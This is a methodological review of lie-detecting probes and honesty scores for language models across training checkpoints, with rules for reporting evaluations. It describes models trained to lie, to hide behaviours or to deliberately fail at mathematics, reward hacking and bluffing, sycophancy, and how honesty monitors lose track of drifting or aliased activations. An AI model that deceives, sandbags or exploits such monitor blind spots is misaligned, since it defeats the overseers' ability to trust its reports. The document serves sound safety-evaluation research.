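In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found a slower decline when they followed a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Their probe identified which of several tasks a prompt had assigned to a given name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe's fell only to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss, although Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the two figures don't cleanly separate information that moved from information that was lost.

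Such drift can look like better behaviour. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a training run that penalised a model whenever a probe flagged its output as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task). The model never hacked during the run, so every flag was a false alarm. Its activations still drifted, and the probe stopped flagging some outputs as a result. This made the probe appear more accurate, but it would probably also have missed real hacks later on, according to the paper. An honesty score based on such a probe would have risen even though the model had never misbehaved.

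A refitted probe can follow a representation that moves, but each new fit may detect something different. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this in a model that was not trained between measurements. In the paper's game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu tried 15 versions of the instruction about rivals on Llama 3.1 8B, fitted probes for the bit on conversations with allies, and tested them on conversations with rivals.

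When Jayabahu refitted the probe for each version, the AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted on a reference version and then frozen, had an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. Two versions led the model to lie to rivals equally often, about 80% of the time, yet their refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. If these versions had been checkpoints, the refitted probes would have suggested that the truth repeatedly became hidden and then reappeared during training.

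A refitted probe sometimes works better than a frozen one. Jayabahu also took a probe from the game with a stated bit and applied it to a version in which Gemma 2 9B had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The frozen probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, while probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000.

A third policy is to translate the new activations into the old ones. Evaluators run the same texts through both checkpoints and look for a matrix M and a constant shift c such that

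h(old) ≈ M h(new) + c.

They then apply the old probe to M h(new) + c. This needs no labels, and in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* it restored the probe's performance in all nine cases. But if the texts include statements on which the model's belief has changed, the map may partly turn the new belief back into the old one, so texts unrelated to the training are safer.

### Why a probe can confuse the truth with the expected answer

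For one of Jayabahu's 14 versions, the refitted and frozen probes both identified the bit perfectly in new conversations with allies. In the same conversations with rivals, the refitted probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the frozen probe's was 0.986. The usual check, accuracy on held-out examples like those used for fitting, did not reveal this difference.

The reason is that two labels coincide wherever the model is supposed to be truthful.

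| Conversation with | True bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

A probe fitted on the first two rows receives the same labels whether they mark the truth or the answer that the model is about to give. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Researchers cannot tell from these data which of the two the probe has learned. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the expected answer must add up to 1. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.080 for the truth has an AUROC of 0.920 for the expected answer.

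This matters for checkpoints because an early, truthful checkpoint supplies only aliased examples, in which what the model says matches the truth. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes fitted on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. Probes fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals, using the true bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

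The better probes had the advantage of about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which evaluators of a new model may not have. They may also have read a copy of the bit from the system prompt instead of anything like a belief. Still, the result shows that an AUROC near 0 doesn't prove that the truth has disappeared from the activations.

Suppose an honesty score counts how often a model's statements contradict a probe's reading of the truth. If the probe is aliased, meaning it has learned what the model will say instead of what is true, the statements never contradict it, and a model that lies to every rival gets a perfect score.

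### A two-by-two check

Evaluators can apply both the old and the new probe to both checkpoints. In this invented example, checkpoints A and B answer the same 1,000 prompts, and the table gives the share of answers that each probe flags as deceptive.

| | Activations from A | Activations from B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to A | 20% | 12% |
| Probe fitted to B | 21% | 19% |

An evaluator who keeps the old probe will report that deception fell from 20% to 12%. One who refits the probe will report a fall from 20% to 19%, and one who applies the new probe to both checkpoints will report a fall from 21% to 19%. Each difference has a standard error of just under 2 points, so the two smaller changes could be due to chance.

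The probes give nearly the same result for A but differ by 7 points on B. A plausible explanation is that the old probe no longer detects some of B's lies. In that case, deception fell by only 1 or 2 points, and the other 6 or 7 points of the apparent gain come from a change in the readout. The threshold may account for some of those 6 or 7 points, if training lowered all the old probe's scores by a similar amount.

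The same four numbers would appear if the old probe were right. Suppose B lies in 12% of its answers, but training gave it a blunt style that is common in the deceptive examples used to fit the new probe. The new probe would then flag another 7% of B's answers, all of them honest. It would still look reasonable on A, where the style is rare.

Evaluators have to look at the answers to decide between these explanations. The new probe flags 190 of B's answers and the old one flags 120, so at least 70 are flagged only by the new probe. If most of those are lies, the old probe is out of date, and if most are honest, the new probe is at fault. Evaluators would have to check the answers even if the two probes agreed, because aliasing could affect both.

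### Evidence that a readout can survive training

The direction that separates true from false statements seems fairly stable across checkpoints. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, fitted probes to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only learned to predict text. They then tested these probes on two later versions, one fine-tuned on example conversations and the other the finished Instruct model. On six sets of simple statements, the base model's probes were between 2.3 points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than probes fitted to the later versions.

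Even when a probe's direction still works on another checkpoint, flag rates may not be comparable, because the probe's accuracy can change. On statements about cities, the base model's probe was 81% accurate on the base model and 96% accurate on the Instruct model. Some directions also become much less effective between checkpoints. When Du and colleagues added the Instruct model's own refusal direction to its activations, the model refused every harmless request. Adding the base model's refusal direction instead made it refuse only 8%.

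Training can make a model less honest while leaving the truth readable from its activations. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used reinforcement learning on logic puzzles in which a model must say whether a conclusion follows from given rules. The answer "derivable" earned some reward even without a valid proof, so bluffing was a safe way to earn reward. In some runs, the model ended up bluffing on most puzzles whose conclusion did not follow. After honesty had collapsed, a linear probe fitted before this training could still read the correct answer on the puzzles with shorter proofs.

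Hollinsworth and colleagues come closest to testing an honesty score. Their main measure was the share of answers that were deceptive but that the lie detector missed. To detect lies, they fed the trained model's answers into the original model and applied the original probe there. When they instead fitted and applied a probe on the trained model's activations, the results for Llama 8B and 70B differed by no more than the variation between training runs.

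Using the original model as a fixed reader keeps both the reader and the probe the same across checkpoints. It worked here partly because the prompts contained the facts that the model lied about, so the original model could detect when an answer misrepresented them. It couldn't detect lies about a secret that only the trained model has learned. The comparison also changed the reader and the probe together, so it doesn't show how the old probe would have performed on the new activations. The researchers deliberately kept the trained model's output close to that of its starting point, so heavier training might have had a larger effect.

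### Evidence that training changes the readout

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic lying, in which a model drops its own answer for one the user prefers. They tested whether probes fitted to other kinds of true and false statements, such as definitions and facts about fictional worlds, also detected these lies. For two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.74 in both base versions, but 0.59 and 0.62 respectively in the chat versions.

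The drop occurred even though each version had its own probes. A probe fitted on all kinds of statements together, including sycophantic lies, still worked well on the 70-billion-parameter chat model. So the chat model has a direction that covers these lies, but evaluators without examples of sycophancy would probably miss it. Ying and colleagues note that chat models are more sycophantic than base models, so an honesty score could improve during chat training while this form of dishonesty gets worse.

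Their result is compatible with that of Du and colleagues, because the direction for plain factual statements may stay the same while its relation to sycophantic lies changes.

After fine-tuning, a probe can also look better for the wrong reason. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Before fine-tuning, probes separated correct from incorrect material with AUROCs of about 0.72 to 0.84. Afterwards, probes separated the two copies' activations almost perfectly.

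Zolfaghari then fine-tuned two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes could tell these copies apart too, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. Any two training runs leave different traces in the activations, so a probe can succeed by recognising the run. These traces don't explain the whole result, because the honesty direction overlapped little with them. But on reworded questions the honesty direction's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely better than guessing. Zolfaghari does not claim that the copies trained on wrong answers still knew the right ones, so the near-perfect figure is weak evidence that probes can detect lies.

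### Detectors on models trained to lie

The drop is sharpest in the models that Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned to deny a hidden behaviour, such as assuming the user's gender or deliberately failing at mathematics. The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors, each fitted separately to each trained model.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
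| Probe of the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe of the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier of replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 flags the same share of lies as of honest answers, so its flag rate would stay the same even if the model went from never lying to always lying.

Unlike the models in the first column, those in the second learned to lie through fine-tuning and lied about themselves instead of about trivia. To separate these two differences, Cooney and colleagues took the models that hide what they assume about the user's gender and recreated them with a system prompt instead of fine-tuning. The first and third detectors also did poorly on these versions, with balanced accuracies near chance, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie whether it is prompted or trained. The probe of the reply to "did you lie?"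 reached 0.85, so its lower accuracy on the fine-tuned versions is more likely to come from the training than from the kind of lie. However, this check covers only one of the behaviours and two closely related base models.

A judge that read the models' reasoning did much better on the trained models, scoring 0.82. That score is inflated because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

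### What a trend needs

Comparing flag rates across checkpoints requires the same conditions as comparing them across models, such as identical prompts and a detector that works equally well on every checkpoint. A falling flag rate is evidence of growing honesty only if four more conditions also hold.

1. Frozen and refitted probes both show the change, and it is of a similar size.
2. The examples used to fit the probe include some in which the truth differs from what the model says.
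3. Tasks that depend on a belief give the same picture of it as direct questions.
4. The change is larger than the variation between repeated training runs, and larger than the change that unrelated training produces.

Checking the last condition requires a control checkpoint. Suppose the developers also train A on cooking recipes, which should not make it more honest, for as many steps as the honesty training took. If the old probe flags 14% of the resulting checkpoint's answers, further training of any kind could account for 6 of the 8 points between A and B, leaving about 2 points attributable to the honesty training.

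## Which reporting rules would make comparisons meaningful?

A comparison of two models or checkpoints can depend on which prompts the evaluators chose. Using more prompts makes the comparison more reliable, and generalizability theory can be used to calculate how many are enough. The theory comes from educational testing, where researchers use it to estimate how much of a mark reflects the student and how much reflects the examiner and the choice of questions.

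### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose evaluators test every model with the same k prompts and the same n question sets, each a batch of test questions. The generalizability coefficient is

G = M / [M + P/k + Q/n + R/(kn)].

M is the variance between the models' average scores. P is the variance of the interaction between models and prompts, Q is the variance of the interaction between models and question sets, and R is the remaining variance. The formula leaves out shifts that all models share, so it applies to rankings but not to absolute scores.

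The table uses invented variances of M = 4, P = 12, Q = 1 and R = 3.

| Prompts | Question sets | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 / (4 + 12 + 1 + 3) | 0.20 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 4 / (4 + 12) | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 / (4 + 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.03) | 0.75 |
| 20 | 10 | 4 / (4 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.015) | 0.85 |

Researchers usually want a coefficient of at least 0.80. With these variances, reaching 0.80 takes 14 prompts if there are ten question sets, and it is impossible with only one prompt, however many questions are used.

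For probes of evaluation awareness, Noël estimates that a comparison needs about nine prompts. This assumes that the models differ as much as their published scores suggest, which is generous because those scores came from a single prompt and so include its interaction with each model. With the variances Noël measured on the four Qwen2.5 models, the coefficient could not reach 0.80 with any number of prompts. It levelled off at 0.541 because the number of questions was fixed, so the term Q/n never shrank. Adding questions would remove that limit, but Noël's figures imply that even with unlimited questions the comparison would need roughly 190 prompts. On the OLMo 2 models, which differ more clearly, the measured variances imply that ten prompts are needed.

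These counts treat the prompts as independent, but Noël's 36 prompts were combinations of only six test framings and six framings for ordinary use. Treating them as 36 separate prompts gives a coefficient of 0.629, while accounting for the shared framings lowers it to 0.257. By that stricter calculation, a study would need 56 test framings. Readers can't work this out from the list of prompts alone, so evaluators should also explain how they built it.

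An honesty score may need more or fewer prompts than this. In two applications described in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance on a safety benchmark and 2.7% on a multiple-choice test. On the safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8%. The paper recommends running a small pilot study that varies everything likely to matter, then calculating where extra effort would reduce the error most.

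### The smallest difference a design can detect

The coefficient describes a whole group of models, but readers often want to know whether one particular gap is real. The error terms in the formula add up to

E = P/k + Q/n + R/(kn),

and the smallest detectable difference between two models is about 1.96 × √(2E). The 2 is there because both models' scores contain error.

With ten prompts and ten question sets, E is 1.33 and the smallest detectable difference is 3.2 points. The models' average scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, so two models picked at random typically differ by about 2.8 points (2 × √2). This design would therefore miss many ordinary differences between models, even though its coefficient is 0.75. Using twenty prompts lowers the smallest detectable difference to 2.3 points. With only one prompt, it is 11.1 points for a single question set and still 9.6 for an unlimited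 number.

A true gap of this size would be statistically significant only about half the time. To find the gap they would detect 80% of the time, evaluators should replace 1.96 with 2.8, which raises the figure for ten prompts and ten question sets from 3.2 to 4.6 points.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) calculated the smallest detectable differences for benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers. They ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the median of 60 improvements claimed in published papers was 0.28. Most of those papers used benchmarks that Anand didn't measure, so the comparison is rough. But 17 of the claimed improvements were on MT-Bench, which Anand did measure, and all 17 were smaller than its smallest detectable difference.

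Ordinary error bars hide this problem because they shrink with every added question, even when the prompt and the judge stay the same. *Hidden Measurement Error* demonstrates this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With 2,000 comparisons per sample, the usual 95% interval contained the average over all prompts and judges only 78% of the time, a lower rate than with 100 comparisons.

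### What averaging cannot repair

Averaging over several judges can stabilise a ranking without stabilising the scores. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different companies score 1,946 corporate earnings calls on 13 measures, such as optimism and clarity. The average over the seven models ranked the calls reliably, with a coefficient of at least 0.80, on ten measures, but the score levels were that reliable on only five. If honesty judges behave similarly, a panel's average may reliably rank models by how much they lie, while the reported lying rate still depends on which judges are on the panel.

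Improving the grading protocol can help more than adding judges. Anand had judges grade the same MT-Bench answers in two ways. With a generic scale from 0 to 5, 18 judges would be needed to reach a coefficient of 0.80 on 30 questions. With the benchmark's own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers for some questions, three would be enough. Asking judges which of two answers was better made them agree so closely that one judge was enough, but it introduced a bias, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

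High reliability also doesn't mean the score measures the right thing. A probe can be highly reliable while tracking an irrelevant feature. On a set of article summaries, Anand increased the panel from one judge to nine and the articles from 10 to 50. The reliability coefficient rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but agreement with human experts (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings) rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. Regardless of size, the panel identified the experts' three best systems only 23% to 32% of the time, compared with 19% by chance.

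### Eight things to report

Each of these rules would have exposed or prevented a problem described earlier.

1. Publish the exact prompts, decoding settings, model versions and judge. Two laboratories' MASK scores for Llama 3.1 8B differ by about 20 points, and nobody can trace the cause without these details.
2. Report the score under every prompt. An average can hide the fact that two models change places.
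3. Show how the result varies over layers. The best of many layers usually owes part of its lead to luck.
4. Score a content-free control by the same procedure. A probe that has learned nothing can still look accurate.
5. State every use of labels, including for choosing the layer and the probe's sign. Reversing the sign turns an honesty score of 80% into one of 20%.
6. Report the threshold and the texts used to set it. One threshold based on ordinary replies caught none of 139 lies, although the probe ranked those lies well.
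7. Give refusals, evasive answers and missing beliefs separately. Whether they count as honest decided which of two Llama models ranked higher on MASK.
8. Report the smallest difference the design can detect. Readers otherwise can't tell whether a lead of 3 points means anything.

The rule about separate prompts applies to AUROC as well as to the score. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of models' confidence in their own false answers, warns that an AUROC calculated across several prompting conditions may partly reflect differences between the conditions. A detector can therefore look accurate even if it only recognises which prompt the model received.

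Missing answers can distort estimates of how much prompts matter. In the multiple-choice study, one prompt had no instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many responses before they included a choice. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. The study measured accuracy, but an honesty score that counts every unfinished answer as honest could be just as misleading.

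Few papers give readers this much information. Anand examined 227 papers that used a language model as a judge to compare systems. About 91% named the judge, 46% gave some measure of uncertainty, and 20% stated whether the authors had run the evaluation more than once. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a public collection of evaluation records, treats each missing detail as a claim that nobody has made. Readers of honesty scores could likewise treat a report that gives no results for other prompts as making no claim that its ranking holds for them.

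Official guidance doesn't yet provide these rules. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, leaves the interpretation of results out of scope in its best-practice document for automated evaluations.

### How to build a content-free control

A content-free control is a direction or probe that carries no relevant information but goes through the same scoring procedure as the real one. Noël's version suits any probe built by averaging the differences within contrast pairs. The real direction is

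d = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two activations in pair i and N is the number of pairs. The control multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random before averaging. It uses the same texts and layers as the real direction but no longer depends on which text in a pair had which framing. Repeating this 200 times gives an average and a standard deviation for what chance alone can produce.

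Noël built such controls for four Qwen2.5 models with published evaluation-awareness scores. The published code included two prompt formats but didn't record which one had produced the scores, so Noël tried both. The average control score was between 70% and 116% of the published score. Only one model scored at least two standard deviations above its control under the first format, and two different models did under the second.

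The largest model had a published score of 0.190, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69 or 0.31. The average control scored higher, at 0.220 under one format and 0.203 under the other. Random directions did so well partly because the two classes of test prompts differed a great deal in wording. A classifier that only counted words could separate them with an AUROC of 0.993. Deception probes face the same risk if the lies in a test are longer or more formal than the honest answers.

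A probe can fail to beat its control even when the activations contain something of interest, and it can beat the control by learning a difference between the framings other than the one it was meant to detect. Subtracting the control's score doesn't make a ranking meaningful either. In one analysis, expressing scores relative to the control made the method better at ranking models, raising the coefficient from 0.123 to 0.484, but two of the four Qwen2.5 models scored below their controls on average and so showed no sign of evaluation awareness.

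Evaluators should decide how far a score must exceed its control before they see the results. Noël's own paper shows how easy it is to change a test afterwards. To check whether prompts gave repeatable trends, Noël first required the trends' signs to agree in 75% of cases, but only 70% did. Noël then required 90% agreement among the quarter of prompts with the strongest trends, and the data passed. Noël discloses the change and no longer relies on that test.

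### Minimum reports for three kinds of claim

A report on one model can be fairly short. It needs to describe the protocol and give the score under each prompt, with separate shares for lies, honest answers, evasions and missing beliefs. If the score comes from a probe, the report also needs to include the results for other layers, the control, the threshold and how labels were used.

A report should also state what its percentage refers to. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second estimate is less certain because the evaluators could have drawn other questions. The same distinction applies to honesty, so "the model lied on 20% of these 1,000 questions" is a narrower claim than "the model lies 20% of the time under pressure".

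A ranking needs all of this for every model, measured with the same prompts and questions. The report should include a table of scores by model and prompt, the generalizability coefficient with its uncertainty, and the smallest detectable difference. It should also show how accurate the detector is on each model and whether the ranking changes under a different rule for counting evasions.

Reporting rules should also allow rankings to leave some pairs of models undecided. Li and Ni (2026) propose a procedure for this in *Measured or Real?* and test it on the accuracy of 15 small open-weight models.

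1. Average each model's results over different wordings and answer orders, but keep settings that a report would name, such as the number of worked examples in the prompt, separate.
2. Calculate the gap between each pair of models in each setting, with intervals wide enough to cover all the gaps at once in 95% of studies.
3. Name a winner only if the same model is clearly ahead in every setting. If different models are clearly ahead in different settings, report a reversal. Otherwise, leave the pair undecided.

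Across four benchmarks and 270 pairs, this procedure found 221 winners and 16 reversals, and left 33 pairs undecided. Averaging over the settings instead gave a winner for 254 pairs, including 15 of the 16 reversals. In simulations where the ranking was the same in every setting, however, the more cautious procedure found the right winner for only 89.5% of pairs, while averaging found a winner for nearly all of them.

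A report comparing checkpoints needs to use the same prompts and judge throughout, give results from both the old and the refitted probe, and include a control checkpoint that received unrelated training. It should also show which questions had different scores, because a model could stop lying about product safety and start lying about its own instructions without changing its overall score.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found this kind of movement in accuracy. Each model answered 2,000 questions ten times. Cacioli counted a question as reliably changed if its share of correct answers differed between two models by more than 1.96 times the standard error of that difference. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 8B overall, but it did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%.

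Some of these changes are probably noise. Cacioli used one standard error for all questions, which made a change of 17 percentage points count as reliable. But if both versions get a question right half the time, the difference between them has a standard error of about 22 points after ten runs each. Cacioli therefore shuffled the version labels to see how many changes chance would produce. Improvements exceeded that number for the Llama models and for a pair of Qwen models, but declines exceeded it only for the Llama models. To find out which lies a round of training removed, developers would need more than ten runs per question or would have to group similar questions.

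### Cost, closed models and other objections

Evaluators can often test more prompts without increasing the total amount of testing by using fewer questions. With the invented variances, ten prompts and ten question sets give 100 combinations and a coefficient of 0.75. Twenty-five prompts and four question sets also give 100 combinations, but the coefficient rises to 4 / (4 + 0.48 + 0.25 + 0.03) = 0.84.

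Probes that need no model training are quick to refit. Noël's main experiments on ten models took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Scores that rely on written answers and a judge cost more, and extra measurements soon add little precision. On the safety benchmark in *Hidden Measurement Error*, going from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A developer deciding whether to release a model can probably afford three prompts and three judges.

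A more basic objection is that researchers write prompts on purpose rather than drawing them at random from a population, so a coefficient based on 20 prompts may not hold for a 21st of a different kind. Li and Ni average only over interchangeable choices, and one of their examples shows why. On a set of school science questions, Llama 3.2 3B beat Qwen2 1.5B by 3.8 points with no worked examples in the prompt and lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging these results gives Qwen a 6.4-point lead, which doesn't describe how the models compare in either setting.

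Naming the prompt setting does not fully specify the prompt. When Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns of the conversation, Llama's accuracy rose from 67% to 89%. New wordings changed which option scored higher in only 34 of 1,324 checks, but all the wordings were for the same kind of multiple-choice test. Evaluators should therefore claim only that a ranking holds for prompts like the ones they used. If they are unsure whether two prompts are interchangeable, they should report the results for each separately, because the worst outcome of doing so is that some real differences go undetected.

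Reporting each kind of deception separately also reveals differences that an average would hide. Suppose one model conceals facts in 35% of cases and tells white lies in 5%, while another does each in 20%. Both average 20%, but a hospital choosing between them would want to know which one conceals facts more often.

Reports should also give a detector's results separately for each kind of lie. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to spot lies told by four open-weight models. With full access to the activations, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, in which Llama 3.3 70B gave a false answer to a hazardous question, it was 0.49, which is about chance. A single average over all these lies would hide that failure.

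Closed models are harder to compare because outside evaluators usually can't read their activations. Evaluators can still compare them using scores based on answers, as long as they score every model the same way. Li and Ni's procedure, for example, needs only a verdict on each answer. Evaluators should also request a fixed version of each model, since a company can change which model a general product name refers to during a study.

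Lies can be detected from text alone, though less accurately than with activations. With 3,000 labelled transcripts and no activations, Goyal and colleagues' detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With activations from one layer, they reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. These figures are for lies that a system prompt had requested, which are probably among the easiest to detect. When the detectors used only the text of the reply, their accuracy varied between models, from 0.78 on Mistral's to 0.91 on Google's. A ranking of closed models would therefore need a separate check of the detector's accuracy on each one.

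Evaluators shouldn't rank an open model's probe score against a closed model's text-based score, because any gap could come from the difference in method. They can rank all the models by their text-based scores and report probe results separately for the open ones. A company could also run a published probe procedure on its own model and release the probe and control scores without giving outsiders access to the activations.
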